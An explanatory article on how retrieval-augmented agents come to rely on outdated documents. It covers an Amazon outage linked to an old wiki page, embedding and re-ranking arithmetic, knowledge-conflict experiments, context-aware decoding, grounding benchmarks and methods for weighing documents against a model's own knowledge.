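# Stale and unreliable sources in retrieval-augmented agents

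## How an agent comes to rely on an outdated page

A language model can draw on its trained-in knowledge and its context when it answers. Its trained-in knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, the numbers set by training. Its context is everything it reads before answering, including any documents a search program fetched for the question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the practice of fetching documents and placing them in the context. Much of its appeal is that a business can correct a document in minutes but can't easily retrain a model. An agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as search, code execution or stored notes. An agent that looks things up inherits the faults of the documents it finds. One common fault is staleness. A stale document was correct when it was written but no longer applies when the question is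 asked, and models often rely on such documents anyway.

In March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site, Amazon publicly acknowledged that one of the incidents had involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and the company had since updated its internal guidance. Amazon denied most of the other press coverage. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had no part in them, and that engineers who use AI tools faced no new approval rules. It called the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

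The statement was a reply to the Financial Times, which had seen internal documents. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) relayed for Fortune the newspaper's first report that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and counted AI-assisted changes among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the newspaper's story, added that the briefing note also listed "novel GenAI usage" that lacked established safeguards. A day after Rogelberg's article, Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also in Fortune, relayed the Financial Times's further claims that four high-severity incidents had hit the site in a single week and that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had disappeared from a meeting document before the meeting.

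It is unclear how much damage the wiki page did. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, attributed an outage on 2 March partly to Amazon's AI assistant Q and put the loss at about 120,000 orders, but did not link that outage to the wiki. In the wiki incident, the tool gave advice and an engineer carried it out. An agent with permission to change the system could have acted without the engineer, the last person who might have known that the page was old.

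### From a document to an answer

Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days to return goods and later extends this to 60. These figures come from an example of such a policy change in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026). The shop publishes a new page, but nobody deletes the old one, so both are in its knowledge store, the collection of documents, records or notes from which an agent retrieves information.

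Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program splits each document into passages. Splitting can remove the evidence of a passage's age. For example, a passage that states a 30-day rule may be separated from the line at the top of the page that gives the date. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors.

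When a customer asks "How long do I have to return this?", the same embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The search program compares it with every stored passage, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of a passage. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. The program keeps the closest passages, perhaps five or eight. Keyword search, the older method, finds passages by counting shared words, and neither method takes a passage's age into account.

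A re-ranker may then reorder the candidates before any of them reaches the model. It is a second model or a rule, and it can use information that similarity ignores. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes one such rule, which mixes similarity with age:

score = α · cos(q, d) + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age / h)

The weight α, by default 0.7, sets how much similarity counts. The half-life h, by default 14 days, is how long it takes for a document's credit for newness to halve. Suppose both refund passages have a similarity of 0.80 to the question, the 60-day passage is 10 days old and the 30-day passage is 400 days old. The new passage scores 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74, while the old one scores 0.56 because its credit for newness is almost zero. The rule works here, but it can only reorder what the search returns, and in varied collections the newest relevant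 item often isn't among the closest matches.

The selected passages go into the context with the question and any standing instructions, and the model writes its answer without seeing what the search left out. If only the 30-day passage was selected, nothing in the context indicates a change, so "30 days" is a reasonable answer.

A simple question-answering system stops there. An agent may go on to refuse the refund or save the 30-day limit in its agent memory, a knowledge store that it writes itself and reads in later tasks. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, gives the example of a coding assistant that learns a codebase over many sessions. Even after someone corrects the page, the agent can still retrieve the outdated note from its memory.

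### Why both versions match the question

Xu asserts, without measuring it, that the question is about equally similar to the 30-day and the 60-day version. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar. It gave 13 embedding models 1,000 synthetic questions about finance, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For example, if the question is who owns over 15% of a company, the answer describing an investor with a 20% stake should be closer to the question than the one describing a 5% stake. The models picked the right answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Embedding models built on large language models did a little better than the older kind, at 56% against 51%.

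The refund question, "How long do I have to return this?", is harder than that test in one respect, because it contains no number. Deng and colleagues put a number in each question, so a good enough embedding could in principle have found the right answer. Both refund passages answer the question equally well, and a better embedding model wouldn't solve this because whether a passage is current isn't part of its meaning.

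Small edits also move vectors very little, even when they change the meaning. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity followed the spelling of a number more closely than its size for 19 of 24 models. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "not" to a long sentence about grant funding left the two versions with a similarity of 0.98. Yadav, who makes a memory product that retires superseded facts, found that contradictions of a stored fact had an average similarity to the original of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for rephrasings. The sample was small (22 contradictions and 32 rephrasings), so the difference of 0.01 means little, but the overlap shows that a passage contradicting a stored fact can score as close to it as one that repeats it.

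The most direct evidence comes from *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), which stored every version of 468 real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. The test questions asked for the current value without naming any value. Vector search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, and keyword search did so for 59%. The store held 995 statements, a little over two per fact, so picking a version at random would have done about as well.

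Murshed's sentences came from templates that repeat the subject's full name, which real records do less consistently. When every later statement used a short form of the name ("Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard"), vector search put the current version first for only 11% of the questions. Only the oldest statement then contained the full name, which probably led the search to rank it higher. Vector search may likewise rank a shop's announcement that "returns are now open for 60 days" below the policy it changes if the announcement never repeats that policy's title.

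### Other faults that look alike

The 30-day page is stale because of supersession, meaning that a later statement on the same matter has replaced it. By contrast, a page on which somebody mistyped "90 days" was wrong from the start and may well be new. Xu added errors of this kind to a test collection of synthetic policies, using chat messages, at most ten days old, that gave a wrong figure. On the 18 questions that these messages affected, a search that weighted time still did better than a plain one (71% right against 62%), presumably because it also ranked older versions of the policy lower. However, 18 questions is a very small sample, and a recency rule cannot detect that a new message is wrong.

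Retrieval can also fetch the wrong page, such as the returns policy for business customers. In that case the error is in the search, not the page. Murshed scores this separately, as a "miss", and it happened on under 1% of questions for both kinds of search in the test above. The rate is probably higher in real systems, since the test's store contained only the facts in question. Stale documents also differ from planted ones, which somebody wrote or altered to mislead the model.

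These faults need different fixes. An expiry date would catch the 30-day page but not the typing error. Amazon described its wiki as outdated, which makes the page stale, but the tool inferred its advice from that page and may also have misread it. In that case, an up-to-date page might have led to bad advice too.

### Publication date and validity period

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) stress in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that a document's publication date is different from its validity period, the time during which its statement holds. Whether a document applies at a given time depends only on whether that time falls within its validity period. American courts deferred to federal agencies under the Chevron doctrine for four decades, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A thirty-year-old memo on the doctrine was therefore still accurate in 2023, but one written in 2023 was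 stale by the end of 2024.

The same problem can arise with the refund policy. If the shop announces the 60-day period on 1 June but introduces it on 1 July, the newest page gives the wrong refund period throughout June. Even after 1 July, the old page may still apply to goods that customers bought under the old terms.

The re-ranking formula adjusts scores by publication date alone, so after a year it no longer favors the current policy. The 60-day page is by then 375 days old and still in force, but it has lost its credit for newness, as the old page did. Both score 0.56, so they tie again. A week-old chat message that is equally close to the question but has the wrong figure scores 0.77. A longer half-life would keep the two pages' scores different for longer, but the gap would be smaller at the start.

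For decades, database designers have tracked both when a fact is true and when it was recorded. Yadav traces this distinction to a taxonomy that Snodgrass and Ahn published in 1985. Ordinary documents seldom track both, partly because the end of a validity period is usually still in the future when the author writes. When the shop wrote "30 days", it did not know that the rule would end on 30 June. Only the later page contains that information, so even a capable model can't find the end date if it has only the old page in its context.

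### Conflicts, and the absence of one

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a document and what the model learned in training, or between two documents in the context. The two refund pages conflict with each other, but when they are fetched together the model can at least compare them. Conflicts between documents are common where a store keeps every version. In Murshed's test, the five closest matches from vector search included both a current and an outdated version for 97% of the questions.

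A retrieved document can conflict with what a model learned in training, as when the model has learned newer medical guidance and the search returns the old. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of routine beta-blocker use after certain heart attacks, which was once standard advice but has since been withdrawn or narrowed. They use the term "stale-document poisoning" for cases where an outdated document makes a model wrongly answer a question that it answers correctly without retrieval. In their experiments, this happened to 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, although nobody had told either model to trust the document. Those models date from 2024, but in a stress test of the newer GPT-5.5, a single outdated document made the model wrongly answer 74 of 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly. The model can also be outdated and the document current,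 which is the situation RAG is meant for.

An agent may have no information that contradicts an outdated page. Training rarely gives a model knowledge of a company's internal wiki, and the search may return only the old page. This may have happened in Amazon's incident, but the company has not published enough to tell.

There are four main views on how to handle documents that may be outdated. The first is that the model should follow the retrieved document, because people set up retrieval to override what the model learned earlier. The second is that the model should weigh the document against its own knowledge and other sources, and follow it only as far as the evidence warrants. The third is that the model should report the disagreement and let the user choose. The fourth is that expired documents should be removed before the model reads anything, for example with version-aware retrieval,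 which tracks which text replaced which. Supporters of these views disagree about whether a model can tell from its context that a document has expired, whether the people who maintain the store can tell any better, and who should decide what to do with the page when neither can.

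## The case for following the retrieved document

A model's trained-in knowledge stops at its cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. If a rule changes after that date, the weights can't reflect the change, and the weights alone don't show which facts are out of date. A document written after the cutoff can contain the new rule. When such a document conflicts with the model's trained-in knowledge, the document is more likely to be right, and overruling it defeats the purpose of retrieval.

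Ahmed and colleagues found signs of this limit when they asked 12 models medical questions without giving them any documents. The models answered nearly all questions correctly when the advice had changed years before their training. When it had changed near the end of training or later, accuracy fell to 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The drop was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models, though the recent questions may also have been inherently harder.

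A new document can fill such gaps within days. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked several chatbots about false claims just before it published articles on those claims, and again afterwards. Some chatbots then corrected their answers, often citing the new article. For example, Grok and one Gemini model stopped describing an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real image from the Artemis II mission. In other cases, the chatbots kept giving wrong answers.

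Models' knowledge from training also has gaps for facts that haven't changed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), the best model scored only 54 on AA-Omniscience, which measures recall and invented answers on a scale from −100 to +100.

Following the document also usually serves the operator, the person or company that sets up the system, because operators who supply documents usually want answers from them. Suppose a shop's documents give an unusual 45-day refund period. A model that changes this to the more common 30 days, based on its general knowledge of shops, misstates the shop's policy. Errors are also easier to fix in a document than in the model's weights.

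### When models ignored the passage

Early experiments on knowledge conflicts found that models often relied too little on documents. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number, and replaced that answer in the supporting passage. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in World War I. A model would answer "Taiwan" if it relied on the passage and "Germany" if it relied on its training.

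They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured its reliance on training with a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gave the original answer and p_s is how often it gave the substitute. If a model gives the original answer for 20 of 100 altered passages, the substitute for 50 and something else for 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, although most of those are errors too.

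The main model was T5, trained further to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. It kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and up to 75% of the time after training on questions about news articles. Larger versions kept the original answer more often. When the original answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a version with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

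Longpre and colleagues reduced the problem by adding altered passages to the training data and marking the substitute as the correct answer. The ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered news questions, which the model had not trained on, rose from 21% to 26%, so training the model to rely on the passage also helped when the passage was true.

Later work narrowed these findings. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained with several passages per question. Its memorization ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a set of trivia questions when the search reliably found passages containing the answer. Much of the earlier reliance on memorized answers may therefore have come from training with a single passage that often didn't help. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) added that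 the ratio is not very informative when a model may never have known the original answer. This could affect the 2021 results, because T5 had the original passage in its context when it gave the original answer and may have copied it.

In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) first asked eight models each question without any documents. They then gave each model three passages that contradicted its answer, using correct passages if the model had been wrong and false ones if it had been right. Most of the models mostly followed the passages. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had a memorization ratio of 51% on Natural Questions when its own answer was wrong, but only 18% when its answer was right. It therefore resisted the passages more when they were correct, which supports the case for deferring to the document.

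All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Such resistance has since become rare, at least when the context contains a single document. Ahmed and colleagues tested four open models across medicine, law, software and platform policy, and the models followed current documents in 97–100% of trials.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a way to make a model rely more on its document without retraining it. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Context-aware decoding computes the scores twice, with and without the document, and combines them:

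p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | document, question) − α · logit(y | question)]

Here y is a candidate token, and both runs also include the text the model has written so far. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model decodes as usual. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts.

In one example, a LLaMA model had a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times the country had won, it still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. The numbers that follow are invented, with each answer treated as one token and α set to 1.

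| | "two" | "three" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit without the document | 4 | 1 |
| Logit with the document | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary probability with the document | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusted logit | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 | 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4 |
| Adjusted probability | 12% | 88% |

The document cuts the lead of "two" from 3 points to 0.5, a shift of 2.5 points towards "three". With α at 1, the formula adds the same shift a second time, putting "three" 2 points ahead. If the document had not changed the scores, the formula would not have changed them either.

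Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages altered using Longpre and colleagues' technique. A LLaMA model with 30 billion weights gave the substitute answer for 9.6% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment. The adjustment also raised its score on unaltered passages from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained less. Its largest version went from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered passages but lost three points on the unaltered ones. The researchers attributed the loss to the model having trained on that dataset.

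The same operation also gives more weight to a stale document. If someone asks the question in 2023, the model may have learned about the 2022 final while the search returns a 2021 article that lists only two wins. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, with the two column headings swapped. Ordinary decoding gives the correct answer, "three", a probability of 62%, while context-aware decoding gives the outdated answer, "two", a probability of 88%.

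The formula has no term for the document's age or validity, so it amplifies whatever shift the document causes. Shi and colleagues described the method's purpose as overriding trained-in knowledge with "reliable and trusted information", which assumes someone has already checked the document. Researchers are still refining the method, for instance in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), and some variants balance the document against trained-in knowledge instead of always favoring the document.

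### What grounding benchmarks reward

Developers now routinely measure whether the supplied text supports every factual claim in an answer, a property called grounding. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,719 requests, each paired with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. Several language models act as judges. They first reject answers that don't address the request, so that a model can't do well by being vague, and then count an answer as inaccurate if it contains even one unsupported claim.

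Jacovi and colleagues state that the model must not bring in outside knowledge, "even if conflicting with the context document". Suppose the document is an old guideline that recommends routine beta-blockers after a heart attack. An answer that repeats the recommendation passes, but one that adds that newer guidance has withdrawn it contains an unsupported claim and should fail. A general warning that the guideline may be out of date might pass, because the instructions to two of the three original judges exempted disclaimers from needing support, but the model still could not explain what had changed.

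This is a fair test of whether a model can keep to a text when told to, which many tasks require, such as summarizing a contract. It becomes a problem when developers treat the score as a measure of whether answers are true.

Google DeepMind (2025) made the test part of a larger FACTS suite in December 2025. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the suite's public leaderboard. The overall score is the average of the scores for grounding, image questions, recall and web search. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) reported in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

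Small differences between these scores mean little, because the two judge models in the new version agreed with human raters on 76% and 72% of 320 test answers. Approving every answer would have matched the raters about 79% of the time, although it would have caught no unsupported claims.

The suite's results also offer some support for retrieval. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 31% of the recall questions correctly without tools and 73% of the search questions with a search engine. GPT-5 scored 56% and 78%. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

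Neither test covers facts that change. The recall questions concern stable facts or specify a date, and human raters thought the answers to the search questions were unlikely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues list fast-changing information among the suite's omissions. A model could therefore top the leaderboard even if it couldn't recognize an outdated document.

Commercial tools check grounding in a similar way. A developer using Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* submits an answer and a list of facts to check it against. If the developer includes the old refund page among those facts, the answer "30 days" is supported.

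### Whether the operator can choose the documents

Rewarding a model only for agreeing with its documents does not teach it to reject an expired one, because an answer that departs from the document receives less reward even when it is true. Longpre and colleagues' remedy trained models this way, treating "Taiwan" as the correct answer whenever the passage named Taiwan.

In one of their own tests, the researchers replaced dates and numbers with names, which made the passages nonsensical. On questions close to its training data, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time, and they noted that this could give some protection against planted falsehoods. A model trained to follow every passage would probably lose some of that protection.

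Instructions can have a similar effect. When Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow the document, the rate of stale-document poisoning roughly doubled, to 66% for the Llama model and 75% for the Qwen model. They argue that models need "selective epistemic trust", meaning that they should rely on a document only while it still applies.

Those who favor following the retrieved document can reply that choosing documents is the operator's job. The shop knows when it changed its refund period, but the old page has no end date. A model told to doubt that page would have to guess, and it would sometimes doubt current pages too. ChatGPT keeps its wrong answers more often than its right ones, which shows how badly such guesses can go. On this view, a stale answer is a maintenance fault that the operator should fix in the knowledge store.

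This reply is convincing for a small document store with an owner who retires old pages. It is weaker for an agent that searches the open web, where the operator hasn't chosen the results, and weaker still for agent memory, where the agent wrote the notes itself. Even an operator with full control may neglect to retire old pages, as Amazon's outdated wiki suggests.

The argument from cutoffs doesn't fill this gap, because it only supports following documents newer than the training data. When a document is older, the model may have later information, and following the document can replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it usually did in the GPT-5.5 stress test.

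## The case for weighing the document against other evidence

Supporters of weighing argue that a model should rely on a document only to the extent that the document is likely to be right. The model can judge this from its trained-in knowledge, the other documents in its context, and any signs of the document's origin and age.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Before reading anything, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. It then retrieves a document that gives B. Let r be the probability that a document of this kind is right, and assume that its errors are independent of the model's, so that it is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the model gets wrong. Either B is true and the document is right, which has probability 0.2r, or A is true and the document is wrong, which has probability 0.8(1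 − r). Bayes' rule gives the probability of B as the first case's share of the total:

P(B) = 0.2r / [0.2r + 0.8(1 − r)]

B is more likely than A only if the document's reliability, r, is greater than the model's confidence in A, which is 0.8. At r = 0.9, the probability of B is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. The model should switch to B, but A still has a 31% chance of being right. At r = 0.7, the probability of B is only 0.37, and the model should keep A.

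A document's age affects r. Suppose the document was right when written, and facts of its kind have a 10% chance of changing each year. Then r is 0.90 after one year, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three, so it is above the model's 0.8 at two years but below it at three. Unlike the re-ranking formula, which uses a single half-life, this approach lets an old page about a rule that rarely changes keep most of its weight.

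The independence assumption fails if the model was trained on the same old pages that the search now returns. Both then give the same outdated answer, so their agreement is weak evidence. The model may also have no information about the question, as with most companies' internal rules. It then gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and weighing favors the answer in any document with r above 0.5. This is the same result as following the document, unless the search returns a second document that disagrees.

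### When models give way

Researchers have tested whether models' choices resemble this calculation. Longpre and colleagues' altered passages were a poor test because swapping a single name often left the rest of the passage supporting the original answer. A passage might call London the capital of the USA and then mention the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues used more convincing passages in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023). They asked eight models questions without documents and had each model write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One such passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace.

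The models often resisted the crude swaps but accepted most of the fluent passages. When both passages in the context contradicted the model, ChatGPT's memorization ratio on questions about people, places and works was 3.7%, and GPT-4's was 8.9%. When one passage supported the model and the other contradicted it, the ratios rose to 43% and 65%. Xie and colleagues called this confirmation bias, but Bayes' rule predicts some of it. Two equally reliable documents that disagree cancel out, leaving the model with its original belief.

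Other results are harder to defend as sensible weighing. Adding a second balanced pair of passages raised ChatGPT's ratio from 43% to 63%, when it should have changed nothing. Some of the added passages came from Wikipedia, though, so the two sides may not have been equally convincing. Order also affected a small Llama 2 model, whose ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its answer came first and 83% when it came second. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed with the order.

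Both patterns also appear in Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested it on questions from Xie and colleagues' collection that it had answered in line with its training. When given a document that supported a different answer, the model switched to that answer on 94% of the questions. On a smaller set of 113 questions with edited passages, it switched on 64%. When the context for those 113 questions contained evidence for both answers, the model gave its trained-in answer 65% of the time and the competing answer 7% of the time.

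A stale document is more like the fluent passages than the crude swaps. Its author believed it, so its details are consistent, and a model that checks for internal contradictions will find none.

### Confidence and implausibility

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how confident a model was before it saw a document and how far the document's answer was from the truth, both of which should affect whether the model accepts the document. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers to varying degrees, such as by multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 or replacing names with similar or absurd ones.

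In a test of six models, all six adopted an altered answer from a document less often when it was further from the truth. For example, GPT-4o answered 20 mg when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation without a document. It adopted the correct figure, 30 mg, when a document gave it, and also adopted an altered figure of 45 mg. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

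The models still accepted many errors. When GPT-4o had the right answer and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time. The 2024 version of Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, each model kept its own answer about 4% of the time.

The model's confidence in its own answer had a modest effect on how often it followed the document. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. A 10-point rise in confidence went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in that rate, depending on the subject. At the steepest of these slopes, going from no confidence to certainty would lower the rate by only 45 points.

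GPT-4 also followed documents less often when told to use "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew than when given a strict instruction, and its choices depended more on its confidence. An operator can therefore use one sentence to encourage a model to weigh documents against other evidence, just as Ahmed and colleagues' instruction to follow the document discouraged this.

Checking whether a claim is plausible probably helps much less with stale documents than with typing errors and jokes. A stale figure was once true, so it usually looks reasonable. A 30-day refund period, for example, would give a model no reason to suspect that the shop now allows 60 days.

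Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction to improve the models' choices. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and the correction keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. Because probabilities tend to be much higher when a document is present, a second version compares percentiles instead. For example, it would choose an answer in the 70th percentile of the model's answers without documents over one in the 60th percentile of its answers with documents.

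The second version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75% on what appears to be an even mix of cases where only the model was right and cases where only the document was. When only the model was right, the share of answers that wrongly followed the document fell from 61% to about 21%. When only the document was right, the share that wrongly kept the model's own answer rose from 4% to about 17%. At those rates, the correction improves accuracy only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. It could lower accuracy in a well-kept store, where most conflicts arise because the model is out of date.

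### Weighing documents against one another

Context-aware decoding increases the combined influence of the retrieved documents on the model's output. Two methods from 2025 vary the size of this increase from token to token. One, AdaCAD, strengthens the documents more when they change the model's predictions more, which could make a stale document more influential when what the model learned in training is correct. Neither method chooses among documents that disagree.

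*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that scores each document before the model answers. A program shows the model each document separately and asks whether the document contains enough information to answer the question. The document's confidence score, q, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

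Then, for each token of the answer, the program runs the model once with all the documents and once with each document alone. It calculates a token confidence, c, for each single-document run from the ten highest-scoring candidates for the next token. It measures how widely the scores spread across these candidates (their expected entropy), scales the result to between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from 1. A document that points clearly to one next token therefore gets a higher c than one that leaves many possibilities open.

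Each document's total score is s = q + c. The program picks the documents with the highest and lowest totals, marked + and − below, and adjusts the logits from the run with all the documents:

adjusted logit = logit(all) + (s₊ − s₋) · [logit(+) − logit(−)]

Suppose a search returns the old refund page, the new refund page and a page about delivery. With invented numbers, the old page might have q = 0.95 and c = 0.55, for a total of 1.50. The new page might have q = 0.95 and c = 0.50, for a total of 1.45, and the delivery page q = 0.05 and c = 0.20, for a total of 0.25. The strength of the adjustment is the highest total minus the lowest, or 1.50 − 0.25 = 1.25.

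| | "30" | "60" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with all three pages | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Logit with the old page alone | 5 | 1 |
| Logit with the delivery page alone | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted logit | 2.0 + 1.25 × 4 = 7.0 | 2.2 + 1.25 × 0 = 2.2 |

The method turns a narrow lead for the current answer into a large lead for the outdated one. It would have favored "60" if the new page had scored slightly higher. Both pages contain enough information to answer the question, so q cannot distinguish them. c depends on how clearly a page points to its answer, not on whether the answer still holds. Even if each page carries a date, the program never compares the dates because it scores the pages one at a time.

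The method nevertheless did better than competing methods on a test that included stale documents. Li and colleagues wrote 568 questions about invented company facts, which no model could have learned in training. Each question came with five documents: one correct, one false, one outdated and two irrelevant. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters answered 17.8% of the questions correctly with ordinary decoding and 21.5% with the new method. With ten documents, including two false and two outdated, the scores were 10.6% and 13.0%. Gains on four public question sets were mostly around one point or less.

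Most of the benefit came from q. Removing it lowered a smaller Qwen model's score by 6.3 points with five documents, while removing c made almost no difference. The extra runs raised the time for the five-document test from 5 minutes to 20.

Two features of the test make the result hard to apply to the refund case. The example question asks how far a grocer cut food waste in the second quarter of 2024, and the outdated documents had to describe a different period, so a model could reject them for covering the wrong quarter. The scoring also used only the first sentence of each answer. In one example, the answer from ordinary decoding began by pointing out a discrepancy between the documents, and the judge marked it wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from making the model commit to an answer rather than helping it choose a better one.

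### Learning which sources to trust

Training could in principle teach a model which sources tend to be right. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with artificial sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training texts were definitions linking an alias to a name, and each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Other texts were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living.

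In the first stage of training, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. In the second stage, the model trained only on true definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned to absorb more from those definitions, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently.

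Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned later. They suspect that it involves gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. Learning a definition helps with the related answers if both push the weights in the same direction. They found that these directions matched better for definitions with the reliable tag, even ones the model hadn't yet trained on, but they could not establish why.

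The effect was small, first becoming noticeable in a model with a billion weights and growing with model size. But when definitions with the reliable tag were correct only 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true definitions with the other tag. A model could likewise accept a source's few outdated pages because the source has a good record.

These results concern what a model stores in its weights, not how it treats a document it has just retrieved. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model could use them, but implicit meta-learning did not occur. The experiments also used toy datasets, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs with ordinary training data. Even a model that learned to trust good sources would need some other way to recognize that a page from one of them was out of date.

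### Detecting which source an answer relied on

Developers could more easily check how a model weighs a document against other evidence if they could see whether its answer came from the document or from training. The answer alone often doesn't show this. If a passage names Paris and the model would have answered "Paris" without the passage, the answer is the same whichever source the model used.

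A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Yu and colleagues ran a model twice on the same question, once with a passage supporting the answer it learned in training and once with a passage contradicting it. They subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, layer by layer, and tested whether the differences could predict which answer the model would give when shown the contradicting passage.

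The size of the difference predicted well whether Llama 3.1 would follow the document or keep its trained-in answer. It kept its trained-in answer for only 43 of 777 questions. Given one question of each kind, a predictor based on size ranked the pair correctly about 98% of the time. Simply comparing the model's scores for the two candidate answers did better, at 99.9%.

Yu and colleagues also found a direction in the hidden states that they could use to change whether the model answered from the document or from its training. Pushing the states in that direction switched 24 of 110 Llama answers from the one learned in training to the one in the document. Pushing them the other way made the model rely more on its training. Accuracy stayed near 98% when the passage and the model's training agreed.

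A developer could use this method to make the model rely more on the document or more on its training, but would still have to decide which to favor. The method shows which source the model is following, not which one is right. It also needs a second passage that supports the model's own answer, which an ordinary search may not return. It works only where the sources conflict, so if both give the answer "Paris", it can't show which one the model used.

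### When the model's confidence is out of date

The main objection to weighing is that the 0.8 in the opening example may be wrong. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. In Wu and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o without documents had an average confidence of 68% but was right 47% of the time. A Llama 3 model, also without documents, had an average confidence of 73% but was right 23% of the time. Such overconfidence makes a model give its documents too little weight.

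The errors also varied by subject. On sports records, GPT-4o was underconfident: its average confidence was 50%, but its accuracy was 63%. On news stories from March 2024, which were probably too recent for its training data, its confidence was 47% and its accuracy 9%. Lowering all its confidence scores by the same amount would therefore have improved its calibration on the news but worsened it on the sports records. Newer models may be better calibrated, but Ahmed and colleagues' tests on recently changed medical advice suggest that their knowledge is still weakest for the period near and after their training cutoff.

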